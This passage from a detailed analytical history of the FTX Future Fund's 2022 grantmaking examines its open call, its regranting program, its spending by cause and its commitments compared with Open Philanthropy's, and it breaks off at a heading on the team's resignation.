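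The 4 percent acceptance rate is close to that of Fast Grants. Scott Alexander's grant program funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6 percent, in a later round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Such rates are a poor measure of how strict a funder is, because they depend so much on who applies. One commenter on Beckstead's May post noted that Walmart had reportedly rejected more than 97 percent of job applicants in Washington in 2014. A large majority of applications to the Future Fund were not very focused on its goals, and it accepted a much higher share of those that were.

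### What the money went to

Beckstead and colleagues gave the total as about $26 million in one place and $27 million in another. Using the higher figure, the average grant was about $390,000. Fourteen grants of at least $500,000 accounted for $15 million, and 49 grants of between $50,000 and $500,000 accounted for $12 million. Six grants were below $50,000, even though the fund had refused requests for less than $100,000. It presumably gave some applicants only part of what they requested.

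Projects to protect against pandemics and other biological risks received the most, with 16 grants worth $12 million. One of the largest was $1.2 million for SecureBio, which wanted to screen orders for synthetic DNA, build an early warning system for new diseases, and coordinate work on better protective equipment. AI received 15 grants worth $5 million, including $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine's alignment research at Cornell.

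The list of ideas played a major role in only a few of the 69 projects. The clearest case was Apollo Academic Surveys, which received $250,000 to collect the views of academic experts in many fields and publish them for free, in line with the list's entry on expert polling. The fund also credited the list with shaping Forecasting Our World in Data, a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment, and "a couple of other cases". The fund said this was roughly what it had expected.

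The staff were pleased with the biosecurity proposals. They found several projects they might not otherwise have considered, such as work on better protective equipment and a $140,000 study of whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses. They found fewer projects than they had hoped in the other areas, especially in space governance. Many applicants seemed to have forced an existing project to fit one of the areas of interest.

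### The missing founders

The fund's main disappointment was the shortage of new people. The team had thought there might be capable founders just outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. It thought they might start projects if the fund told them plainly what it wanted and made applying easy. But most of the applications that interested the fund came from people who already belonged to the movement or worked on the same problems.

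A reader of the update objected that the call had been open for only three weeks. In that time, someone with a full-time job and no ties to effective altruism would have had to hear about the fund, understand its aims, come up with a plan and apply. The reader concluded that the result was weak evidence about whether such founders existed. Another commenter, who had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had not heard of the fund until mid-April.

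The fund had made some effort to reach a wider audience. It relied heavily on Twitter, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 214* encouraged the blog's readers to apply. Complete strangers wrote to the fund under its launch post, a few of them after the deadline. They included a campaigner for children's books in California, the chairman of an insurance forum in London and someone who wanted to build an app to save Mexican restaurants from bankruptcy. The call reached a wide range of people, but the fund was looking for those who shared its concerns and could produce a serious plan within three weeks.

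The objection is convincing, because the call could not show how many founders would have come forward if they had been given six months or approached personally. It was still useful to learn that a short, well-advertised round would bring good proposals mostly from people who were already involved.

### Large requests and scalable projects

The fund had also hoped for massively scalable projects. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they were much more interested in projects that started "no larger than they need to be" and could grow after showing signs of success.

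The fund was partly responsible for this. It had set no upper limit on requests, refused small ones, and asked how much money each project could use at its maximum scale. An applicant could easily have taken this as an invitation to ask for a lot of money at once. Many proposals were also too vague for the staff, who preferred a first draft or a prototype to an abstract description.

Proposals from people inside effective altruism were somewhat better than the fund had expected. It had feared they would send the same proposals they were already sending to other EA funders, but some offered new and ambitious plans. Ray Amjad, for example, received $300,000 to start an organization that would find top young students around the world and help them work on long-term problems.

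### Staff time and late decisions

The open call took about twice as much time as the staff had hoped, and they thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour on other work. They also found the call distracting, partly because of the 14-day promise.

They kept that promise for most applicants. About 12 percent of the applications, or roughly 200, took longer, some much longer. These were more complex, arrived close to the deadline, came from unfamiliar fields or asked for larger sums. By 10 May, seven weeks after the deadline, Beckstead reported that about 99 percent of applicants had a decision.

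Many applicants found the wait confusing. When the 14 days were up, they asked in the comments under the launch post whether the fund had received their forms and when it would reply. Some had no confirmation email, and others found it in their spam folder. One person who had sent in two proposals got a single rejection that did not identify which one it was for. Several asked the fund to send everyone a short progress report.

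The fund also gave almost no rejected applicants an explanation. Beckstead wrote that good feedback on so many applications would take a lot of time, and he worried that angry applicants would attack badly worded comments on Twitter or threaten to sue. Bankman-Fried agreed, writing that the fund had to choose between making few grants and giving little feedback. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours also thought the time was better spent judging proposals. He would rather have a 20 percent chance of funding without feedback than a 10 percent chance with it.

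Other commenters thought this exaggerated the difficulty. One suggested a few standard replies that could tell applicants whether their project was outside the fund's scope or whether the reviewers doubted the plan or the team. John Maxwell, who had interviewed programmers for the recruiting company TripleByte, said the company had given every candidate feedback. Interviewers ticked boxes and the system inserted prewritten paragraphs, which took about 30 seconds per person. At that speed, the Future Fund could have answered its roughly 1,630 rejected applicants in about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs and have a lawyer check them. Beckstead said the TripleByte method sounded interesting and that the fund would reconsider the question before any future call.

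Ian David Moss, another commenter, thought the comparison with Fast Grants was misleading. Fast Grants could be informal because it was tiny beside the National Institutes of Health, which spent over $40 billion a year. The FTX Foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, so a scientist rejected by Fast Grants had far more other funders to apply to than many of the Future Fund's applicants did. Moss wanted the fund to hire enough people to communicate properly, which it could easily afford, but he did not want it to slow down or spend less.

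### The decision not to repeat it

The team still considered the return on its time and money reasonable, and it was excited about some of the projects. But it decided not to hold another open call in the next few months, and to return to the idea only when it had more staff and a more efficient process.

Beckstead and colleagues said they would consider spending less time on borderline applications and giving more of the reviewing to contractors and regrantors. They would also consider changing the form so that applicants described more concretely what they would do and how it would improve humanity's chances of surviving and flourishing for thousands of years. Applicants would also give more detail about their existing funding and their applications elsewhere, which would have helped the fund judge whether a project needed its money. Beckstead and colleagues did not mention keeping the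 call open longer.

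## The regranting program

The fund gave budgets to outsiders, called regrantors, who looked for projects among the people and fields they already knew rather than waiting for strangers to apply. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and the fund's staff were more excited about regranting than about any other method they had tried.

### Why the fund wanted outsiders to choose

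A funder with four employees can only consider projects that somebody brings to its attention. A professor may know which students would rather do research than take a job in industry, and an engineer may know which former colleague is ready to start something new, but those people may never think to apply for a grant. The Future Fund hoped that regrantors would use this local knowledge to seed new projects and bring in new people. It expected the best grants to come from regrantors who actively helped start projects.

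In April, the EA Forum user MathiasKB (2022) argued more generally in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* that if every large funder relies on the same signs of talent, such as an impressive degree or a trusted person's recommendation, they will all overlook the same people. MathiasKB compared funders to antivirus programs. Two programs that catch the same 90 percent of viruses are no better than one, but if each catches 90 percent and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99 percent.

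By this reasoning, regrantors are most useful when they think differently from the staff. MathiasKB was enthusiastic about the program but "slightly queasy" about the selection of regrantors, because existing grantmakers might pick people who shared their biases.

Charles He, a commenter on the post, preferred to keep decisions with a small group. He argued that the most important facts about an applicant are often private and hard to write down, and that three to five close colleagues can share them much more easily than a hundred people can. This advantage matters more for a project that needs millions of dollars from the start than for a $20,000 grant to a student whom the regrantor knows well and the staff have never met.

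### How the fund chose regrantors

The fund started with a pilot group of about 20 people in late February and expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors in early April. It also recruited more than 50 grant recommenders, who could propose grants through a short form. The staff deferred somewhat to the recommenders' judgment but did not give them budgets.

The fund wanted regrantors who had relevant expertise, good judgment and varied networks, and whose ideas the staff would probably have missed. It favored people who did not already have easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. Anyone could ask to become a regrantor, but applicants first had to recommend at least one grant, which gave the staff a sample of their judgment.

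Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had partly randomized who took part in which version of the program, and that this had helped prevent quarrels over who received a budget. Randomizing could also have helped them test whether people find better projects when they have their own budgets, since randomly chosen groups should be otherwise similar.

Parker Whitfill, who had urged the fund to follow up on applicants it narrowly rejected, thought the fund might also use the regranting program to learn what makes a good grantmaker, much as economists study judges. Economists often study courts that assign cases at random, because they can then attribute differences in outcomes to the judges. The comparison is imperfect because regrantors found their own candidates, so a regrantor with excellent results might have better judgment than the others or might simply know more talented people.

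### How a regrant worked

The fund set aside over $100 million for regrantors and recommenders to use from April to the end of September. Regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the low end.

A regrantor found a project, handled all discussions with the people who would carry it out, and recommended a grant. The staff approved it unless they saw a reason to object. They looked mainly for conflicts of interest, potential harm, and bad effects on the EA community, and checked that the grant suited the foundation's charitable mission and tax status. They usually decided within 72 hours and then arranged the payment. They were less willing to approve grants to organizations that EA funders commonly supported, because they wanted the program to fund new things.

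Regrantors could fund people they knew. A donor who made individual grants for alignment research asked about this at the launch, saying a ban would have blocked several of their most promising grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner replied that a diverse network helped make a regrantor effective. Regrantors had to disclose any conflict of interest, and the staff could reject the grant if it made them uncomfortable.

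The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later gave its own money to projects the regrantor had seeded. Regrantors could also receive a larger budget if the staff wanted to see more of their work.

Paying regrantors for volume encourages them to spend, which is useful to a fund with more money than projects, but it also gives them a reason to back projects they doubt. Rewarding them for projects that win further funding partly corrects this, since a weak project is less likely to get a second grant. But the same staff decided on the second grants, the quality payments and the larger budgets. A regrantor who wanted any of these had good reason to choose projects the staff would like, even though the fund had recruited regrantors to find projects the staff would miss.

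### The first 168 grants

Beckstead and colleagues divided the grants by size, rounding the amounts:

| Size of grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million |
| $50,000 to just under $500,000 | 47 | $7 million |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million |

Almost two-thirds of the grants were for less than $50,000, and these averaged around $18,000. The 11 largest made up roughly three-quarters of the money. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, whose forecasters would explain the reasoning behind their predictions. The fund also invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events.

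The smaller grants were more varied. Regrantors gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. They also provided $100,000 for an essay contest on criticisms of effective altruism, and $150,000 for Moncef Slaoui to write a memoir covering his time running Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

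AI was the largest cause, with 60 grants worth $11 million. Biological risks received 11 grants worth about $1 million, compared with $12 million through the open call. The fund therefore supported quite different causes depending on whom it asked for ideas, even though its stated interests were the same.

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while some very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. Around 50 people were therefore responsible for most of the program's results. Regrantors worked part-time, and most had been in the program for only about ten weeks, so some of those who had made no grants may still have been looking for opportunities. But the fund could not count on doubling the number of grants by recruiting twice as many regrantors.

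The most active regrantors were not necessarily the best judges, because someone who thinks well of most projects will make more grants than someone who is hard to convince. The staff could correct for this when they chose whose budgets to renew, but they had to decide before most of the projects had produced much.

### New projects that the staff already liked

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they would not have been aware of most of the regrants by default. They also estimated that about 80 percent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. Both can be true, because the staff might never have heard of a promising student but still have agreed that she deserved a grant once somebody told them about her.

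The claims also seem to refer to different quantities. The 80 percent is a share of the money, most of which went to the 11 largest grants. The "majority" appears to refer to the number of grants, and the 110 small grants, which totaled only $2 million, could have made up that majority by themselves. The published figures therefore don't show how much money went to projects that were new to the staff. The amount was probably well above $2 million, since the staff also mentioned larger projects whose founders they had not known about.

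That leaves about 20 percent of the money, or $6 million, for grants where the staff relied more heavily on the regrantor's opinion. So the program was a good test of whether outsiders could find projects, but it gave much less evidence of whether they could choose well when the staff had doubts. If MathiasKB was right about shared blind spots, some of the most valuable grants should be ones the staff would have turned down.

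Beckstead and colleagues offered the 80 percent figure as evidence that regrantors were not wasting money, though they acknowledged that some of the grants might look poor in retrospect. The figure shows that the staff and the regrantors mostly agreed, which is reassuring only if the staff's judgment was good.

### The case of Braden Leach

The fund's best example of a successful regrant was its grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, thought it promising, and offered to find him funding to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that he had to answer soon. The regrantor recommended a grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity. He received $175,000 for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

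The fund's staff had little reason to read a student's law paper, and the open call would have helped Leach only if he had heard of it and already thought of changing his plans. The regrantor knew enough to recognize useful work and, because of the program, had enough money to make a serious offer. The fast decision mattered too, but the staff did not give the law firm's deadline, so it is unclear whether the usual 72 hours would have been quick enough.

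The staff credited the regrantor with making the difference to Leach's choice, which is believable, since few new graduates can turn down a salary without another to replace it. No one yet knew what he would achieve in biosecurity. His grant was also unusually large, at the top of the range for the more than 30 grants that regrantors had made to people developing their skills or changing careers. The smallest was $1,450.

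### Staff time compared with the open call

Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The staff expected the time per dollar to fall further, because much of the work had gone into designing the program.

Regranting and the open call had given out similar amounts of money, so regranting must have taken less than about 60 percent as much staff time. It had also produced more than twice as many grants, so it took less than a quarter as much staff time per grant. The main time saving probably came from not having to read and reject more than 1,600 applications.

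The comparison leaves out everyone else's time. Regrantors had to search for projects and talk to people, and the fund paid them for it. But Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the June update, noted that the open call presumably took much more of applicants' time. If each of its 1,700 applications took only five hours, the total would be 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Most of that effort produced no grant, whereas a regrantor could drop a weak idea after a short conversation. Regranting still appears to have taken less time overall when everyone's hours are counted.

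### Should the fund have named its regrantors?

At the launch, a reader asked who the regrantors were. Aschenbrenner answered that the fund did not plan to publish the list for now. In July, a Forum user called quinn asked for a list of regrantors sorted by subject, so that people could email those who worked in their field.

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, guessed that regrantors would be overwhelmed by requests if the fund published their names. He also thought a public list would turn them into ordinary grantmakers who spent their time sorting applications, when the fund had asked them to use what they already knew. Quinn replied that well-written emails need not be a nuisance, but admitted that the fund could hardly check whether people would write good emails before showing them the list.

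A commenter called Gavin was more worried about manipulation. He thought somebody could read everything a regrantor had written and design a proposal to suit that person's tastes. Publicity could also spoil friendships, especially in a movement where colleagues are often friends, because regrantors would wonder whether everyone they met was after money. A former grantmaker had told him that such flattery was part of why they left grantmaking. Linchuan Zhang, who worked for the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that people in the movement already courted one another for jobs, advice and prestige, and he was not sure that money was clearly worse.

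Gavin recognized that secrecy also had risks. Regrantors might favor their friends, outsiders could not hold them to account, and ambitious people might waste effort socializing with the right crowd in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought these problems were smaller, but pointed out that the open call had previously given people without connections another way to apply. By July the fund had closed the call and withdrawn its public forms. In October, a Forum user asked whether people seeking money were allowed to approach regrantors, and suspected they were not.

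Gavin suggested that a regrantor could publish an anonymous description of what they wanted to fund, with an application form attached. This would have let strangers apply without exposing the regrantor to lobbying. But it would not have made regrantors accountable, because readers still could not have checked whether a regrantor was funding friends.

The public record of the grants was also incomplete. In *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*, the EA Forum user Deogin (2022) wrote that the fund had supported his project on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth and on global catastrophes but had refused to list it on its website. He did not know whether a regrantor had suggested him. In *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, posted in December, Smith (2022) found archived copies of the fund's lists but thought they were shorter than they should be.

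The arguments for keeping regrantors' names secret are good while they still have money to give away, but much weaker afterwards. The fund could have promised to publish the names after the six months ended, along with the grants each person had recommended. Applicants would then have had little to gain from lobbying, and outsiders could have looked for favoritism and seen whose choices turned out well. The main disadvantage would have been to regrantors who wanted to continue, since the staff expected to extend the program in some form.

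### The risk of funding something harmful

Ryan Carey, another participant in the July discussion, warned that a public list would make it easier for a single regrantor to fund a harmful project. An applicant who knew all the names could go from one to the next until somebody agreed.

This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the group does things that most of its members would have rejected. The arithmetic is the same as in MathiasKB's antivirus comparison. Adding independent judges means that fewer good projects are overlooked, but it also makes a bad project more likely to find a supporter.

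Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each regrantor has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly wanting to fund it. If 20 regrantors consider it independently, the chance that at least one wants to fund it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the fund's staff then reviewed the proposal from scratch, with their own independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that it gets funded would fall to about 3 percent. But the fund saved time by not reviewing every proposal from scratch. If its lighter check missed half of the harmful projects, the chance would be 32 percent, more than six times the 5 percent chance with one careful funder.

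In a comment on MathiasKB's post, Stefan Schubert raised the unilateralist's curse as an objection to decentralized funding. The philosopher Michael Plant replied that central funders make the opposite mistake of rejecting projects they should support, and that nobody could say in advance which mistake was worse. MathiasKB accepted Schubert's point and proposed keeping experiments in grantmaking out of dangerous fields. The Future Fund, however, let its regrantors support work on AI and biological risks, where a badly chosen project could do the most damage.

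Another commenter on the post recommended that a central team remove clearly bad projects before others chose among the rest. The Future Fund's screening was similar but came after the regrantor's choice. Ivy Mazzola doubted that refusing money was enough, because the applicant might find another donor. She wanted grantmakers to explain their fears to the applicant and offer a call with an expert on the risks.

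Beckstead and colleagues reported that their screening had stopped some proposals that looked harmful or inappropriate, but not many. They thought it had probably gone better than expected, and that excessive caution might have made them miss some worthwhile grants. But those results don't account for any harmful projects that the screening missed. In three days, a screener can find a conflict of interest or a legal problem, and can often ask a specialist about an obvious danger. It is much harder to judge in that time whether a piece of alignment research will also help someone build more capable AI systems, and the fund had no AI specialist on its staff. The screening was therefore a reasonable safeguard against careless or self-interested regrantors, but a weaker one against well-informed regrantors who were sincerely too optimistic.

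### What regrantors said about the program

Some regrantors told the fund that the program had changed how they saw their role. One, who had helped someone move from the startup world to founding a nonprofit, described becoming "much less complacent" about good ideas that nobody was pursuing. Another had begun encouraging people to start projects or change careers even when a different funder suited them better. If such changes were common, the program had effects beyond the 168 grants. However, the staff chose these quotations for a public update, and regrantors who had not used their budgets might have reported less change.

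People spoke more freely after FTX failed. In the discussion under Deogin's post, Greg Colbourn argued that very few people had controlled most of the movement's money. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the Future Fund had run a large regranting program. Colbourn replied that regrantors could influence how the money was spent but didn't control it, because the fund's staff could veto any grant, even one from a regrantor with a budget.

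Colbourn had been a grant recommender himself. The fund approved 11 of his 21 proposals, which made up 32 percent of the money he had requested. Unless the staff approved some grants for less than he had proposed, the rejected proposals were on average more than twice as large as the approved ones. He believed that regrantors with budgets had a better success rate. Still, the fund approved more than half of his proposals and only 4 percent of applications to the open call, so a recommender's support either helped a lot or was a sign of a much stronger proposal.

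Charlie Guthmann said he was approached by a regrantor and quickly got the impression that this person was anxious about rejection and mainly trying to guess what the staff would approve. He stressed that he had spoken to only one regrantor. If others behaved the same way, the program would have added more people looking for grants but few new opinions about what to fund. That would also help to explain why the staff liked 80 percent of what regrantors funded.

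The veto limited the regrantors' independence, but it was also the main protection against their mistakes. Colbourn thought real decentralization would mean giving regrantors the money outright. He was torn about whether this would be wise because he still took the unilateralist's curse seriously.

### From June to the end of the program

By 1 September, regrantors had committed over $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). They had added roughly $20 million in the eleven weeks since mid-June. That is a little under $2 million a week, close to their pace between the start of the pilot and mid-June. At that rate, they would have committed around $60 million by the end of September, leaving about 40 percent of the original $100 million unused.

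This was a mixed result for a method the fund hoped to scale up. The regrantors moved a lot of money with little staff time, but even a hundred of them, with pay and quick approval of their grants, did not find enough projects to spend their full budgets. Some may have held back because they took the job seriously, which a funder should prefer to a rush of weak grants before the deadline.

The staff had planned to review the program and the quality of its grants more systematically in October. In November, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) that they could no longer process grants.

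## How much the fund committed, and to which causes

By mid-June 2022, three and a half months after it opened, the Future Fund had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments. It had already passed its minimum for the year. More than half the money went to 25 projects that staff had identified on their own, outside the open call and the regranting program.

### The June accounts

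Beckstead and colleagues published these totals on 1 July. The shares and averages are calculated from their rounded figures, so the parts do not add up exactly.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Money | Share of money | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 55% | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 23% | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 20% | $390,000 |
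| All channels | 262 | $132 million | 100% | $504,000 |

Most of the money went to a few dozen organizations. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, about 83 percent of the money. Nearly half of all the grants, 119 of them, were below $50,000, and together they came to about $2 million. The median grant was therefore probably not far above $50,000, about a tenth of the average.

The fund also sorted its grants by cause, using its ten areas of interest and a heading for everything else:

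| Cause | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism | 61 | 23% | $34 million | 26% |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 30 | 11% | $30 million | 23% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 76 | 29% | $20 million | 15% |
| Other | 17 | 6% | $16 million | 12% |
| Empowering Exceptional People | 18 | 7% | $10 million | 8% |
| Epistemic Institutions | 21 | 8% | $8 million | 6% |
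| Economic Growth | 9 | 3% | $7 million | 5% |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 13 | 5% | $3 million | 2% |
| Great Power Relations | 6 | 2% | $2 million | 2% |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 4 | 2% | $1 million | 1% |
| Space Governance | 7 | 3% | under $1 million | under 1% |

AI received more grants than any other cause but ranked third in total funding. Its average grant was about $260,000, compared with about $560,000 for effective altruism and $1 million for biorisk. The averages differ partly because the causes have different costs. A new alignment researcher needs a salary and some computing power, whereas a vaccine developer has to pay for laboratories and clinical trials.

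The ranking by money also depends heavily on two staff-led commitments, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10 million to the vaccine company HelixNano. Without them, effective altruism, biorisk and AI would each have received about $20 million. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how much the fund cared about each cause.

### What the staff chose

The largest staff-led grant was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants. Longview was to spend it on global priorities research (the study of which problems most deserve attention), nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues. This grant makes up nearly all of the "Other" line in the table.

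The Centre for Effective Altruism received $14 million for general support, which covered conferences, student groups and online resources. The fund invested $10 million in HelixNano to pay for laboratory work and the first human trials of a COVID-19 vaccine meant to work against every variant. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer program for promising high school students. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and an office for effective altruist organizations, received $2 million.

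These five commitments totaled $46 million, or 63 percent of the channel. Beckstead and colleagues called them "five of our largest", but they were not exactly the top five. The staff also made one AI grant of about $5 million and two more biorisk grants totaling about $8 million, so at least one of the two biorisk grants was larger than Lightcone's.

The team expected little novelty from this channel. It expected some easy opportunities and fairly good grants, and thought "the best ones would largely get funded anyway". By July it thought these predictions had proved mostly correct. Beckstead had a good basis for them from his years at Open Philanthropy.

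If he was right, much of the $73 million went to projects that other donors would have supported. Open Philanthropy was already funding two of the five organizations. It gave the Centre for Effective Altruism about $7.8 million in February 2022 and the Atlas Fellowship $5 million in March. A second donor can still help an organization grow faster or rely less on the first. But where Open Philanthropy would have covered the same costs, the Future Fund's grant mostly saved Open Philanthropy money, and the benefit depended on how it used the savings.

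In the comments on the resignation statement by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, someone answering for Lightcone, a grant recipient, said they had preferred Bankman-Fried's money to Open Philanthropy's because taking it would leave other funders with more to spend on better things. They had also expected it to come with more freedom. The commenter distrusted Bankman-Fried and had told others so, but thought it acceptable to take money from people of bad character as long as they gave it openly and willingly. A loan to buy property would have meant a much longer relationship, so the commenter had steered Lightcone to a different funder for that.

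### Was this a test of decentralized giving?

The fund said its main purpose for 2022 was to test new ways to give money away, and that it would continue staff-led grantmaking "in the background". Up to June, staff-led grants accounted for more money than the open call and regranting combined.

This was partly unavoidable because even the largest regranting budgets were only a few million dollars, so no regrantor could have paid for a $14 million grant to an established organization. The staff could approve one such grant in the time it took to debate several borderline applications. If "focus" means staff time or the number of projects, the fund's description fits well, since 237 of its 262 grants came through the two experiments. The team also published the breakdown itself.

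Beckstead and colleagues regarded the $15 million Longview grant as another experiment in regranting, this time through an organization with its own grantmakers. Together, Longview and the regrantors, who had $31 million, had the main say in spending $46 million, or 35 percent of the total. The fund's staff chose the recipients of the other 65 percent, including the open call's winners.

### The money for AI

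About 35 percent of the money that regrantors committed went to AI, compared with 19 percent of the open call's money and 7 percent of the staff's. The staff found only one of the 76 AI grants themselves, and the rest came through regranting or the open call.

AI money was nearly as concentrated as the rest. The staff's one AI grant was worth about $5 million, and so was the regrant to Ought, which presumably also counted as AI. Together they made up about half of the $20 million for AI, so the other 74 grants averaged around $135,000.

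The AI figure in the cause table understates what the fund did for AI safety. The table's grant counts add up to exactly 262, so each grant was listed under one cause even if it served several. The staff's only grant listed under AI was worth about $5 million, so the commitments to Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone must all have been counted elsewhere. Yet many alignment researchers publish and criticize one another's ideas on LessWrong, which Lightcone runs. The conferences and student groups that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports persuade some people to work on AI safety and introduce them to future employers. Other grants paid for work on two separate causes, such as the $1 million that the Federation of American Scientists received for three years of work on AI policy and high-skilled immigration.

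The $20 million is best read as the money for projects that were mainly about AI. It leaves out an unknown amount of indirect support from the effective altruism grants. Adding a fixed share of those grants would not correct the figure, because the right share depends on how many people entered AI safety because of a conference or student group, and how many of them would have done so anyway. The effective altruism heading also covered projects with little connection to AI, presumably including a $900,000 blog prize intended to get more people discussing effective altruism and longtermism. Some grants under the AI heading may also have done little for safety.

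### From $132 million to $210 million

ChainCatcher relayed the fund's next totals, which put commitments by 1 September at over $160 million from staff and over $50 million from regrantors, or about $210 million in all. Fortune (2022), writing after the collapse, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by the same date. This matches the staff total, so Fortune's figure almost certainly leaves out the regrants. Comparing it with the June figure of $132 million, which includes them, would make it seem that the fund slowed down sharply over the summer.

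The fund's pace of grantmaking fell only moderately, from about $38 million a month before mid-June to about $31 million a month afterwards. The September figure for staff grants seems to include the open call. Together, staff-led grants and the open call came to $100 million in June, and they grew by about $60 million in the next eleven weeks, three times as much as regranting did. Some of this increase was expected, since the fund had said in June that it would probably make another $25 million in grants soon. The open call had been closed for months and had only a few applications still pending, so nearly all of the growth must have come from projects the staff chose. The fund was therefore relying more on staff-led grants, the method it was not trying to test. If the open call stayed near $27 million, staff-led grants had reached roughly $133 million by September, or 63 percent of all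 the money committed.

None of these totals includes Bankman-Fried's separate investment in Anthropic.

Some people put the fund's giving much lower, at around $100 million. Marcus Abramovitch gave that figure in December, in reply to Smith's question about the old grant lists. About four hours later, Abramovitch gave a calculated total of $132,745,920, apparently from the archived lists. This is very close to the June total, but probably by chance, because the fund kept adding grants to its website after June.

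The public lists also did not reliably show the full total. A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that it updated its website only once a quarter and was due to do so again when FTX collapsed. At the time of the collapse, the website named roughly 200 recipients.

Some commitments on the fund's website were also no longer active. MITRE, an American research organization, declined $485,000 for research on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and asked the fund to remove the grant from the site. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on living standards and global problems, turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer. Neither organization told Bloomberg why. A commenter on the Future Fund's launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship had been on the site on 31 August but later disappeared, and asked what had happened to it.

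### Promised and paid

All of the fund's published totals were commitments, meaning money it had promised. Funders often pay large grants in installments, and recipients may plan their hiring around payments that are years away. According to Fortune, after FTX failed, the news organization ProPublica was still waiting for payments it had expected in April 2023 and April 2024 from Building a Stronger Future, a separate charity linked to Bankman-Fried.

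Bloomberg's source estimated that about $90 million of the Future Fund's promises would never be paid. Subtracting this from $210 million suggests that the fund paid out about $120 million. The true amount would be somewhat lower if the $210 million included offers that recipients had refused, and higher if the fund made many more commitments after 1 September. The estimate also relies on one unnamed person, but it suggests that $100 million is a reasonable rough figure for what the fund paid, though far too low for what it promised.

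Shortly before the collapse, the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. That $90 million was probably money already paid, whereas Bloomberg's $90 million was money that recipients would never get.

Even recipients who had been paid might not keep the money. Bloomberg reported that millions of dollars had come from a bankrupt FTX subsidiary, which raised the risk that the bankruptcy estate would demand it back for FTX's creditors. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness and vaccine access, had received a $25,000 grant in May from North Dimension, one of more than 130 companies that went bankrupt with FTX. It had spent that money, but was now leaving untouched another $350,000 it had received in August.

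### Beside Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy was still a much larger funder overall. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. Of this, $350 million went to charities that GiveWell recommended, leaving about $300 million for longtermism, farm animal welfare, scientific research, foreign aid policy and everything else. Open Philanthropy also awarded $150 million that year to programs at other grantmakers, which it judged by its standards for global health and wellbeing. If the $650 million includes those awards, only about $150 million remains for all other causes.

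Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants in 2022 therefore came to less than about $300 million, and perhaps less than $150 million. The Future Fund had promised $210 million in six months, which was at least two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's longtermist total for the year and may well have exceeded it. Berger wrote that about 30 percent of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to longtermist causes. Applied to 2022 alone, that share would be about $195 million, but his percentage covers all of its giving up to the end of that year.

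The Future Fund was among the largest funders of AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey posted on LessWrong, used the fund's grants database to estimate that it gave about $32 million to AI safety in about five months, between February and August 2022. The survey estimated that in all of 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest funder, spent about $30 million. The $32 million excludes grants made after 1 August because many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

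These AI figures are reasonably comparable, because Open Philanthropy also counted most of its support for the effective altruism community separately. But its AI grants tended to be much larger, averaging $1.67 million over the years according to the survey, more than six times the Future Fund's average in June.

Open Philanthropy could not take over all of the Future Fund's commitments. Berger wrote that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how good a project now had to be to get funding. To set that standard, it ranked nearly all of its own grants from the previous 18 months together with some made by FTX-linked funders, according to its post *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. It also opened a program for Future Fund grantees affected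 by the collapse.

### The resignation

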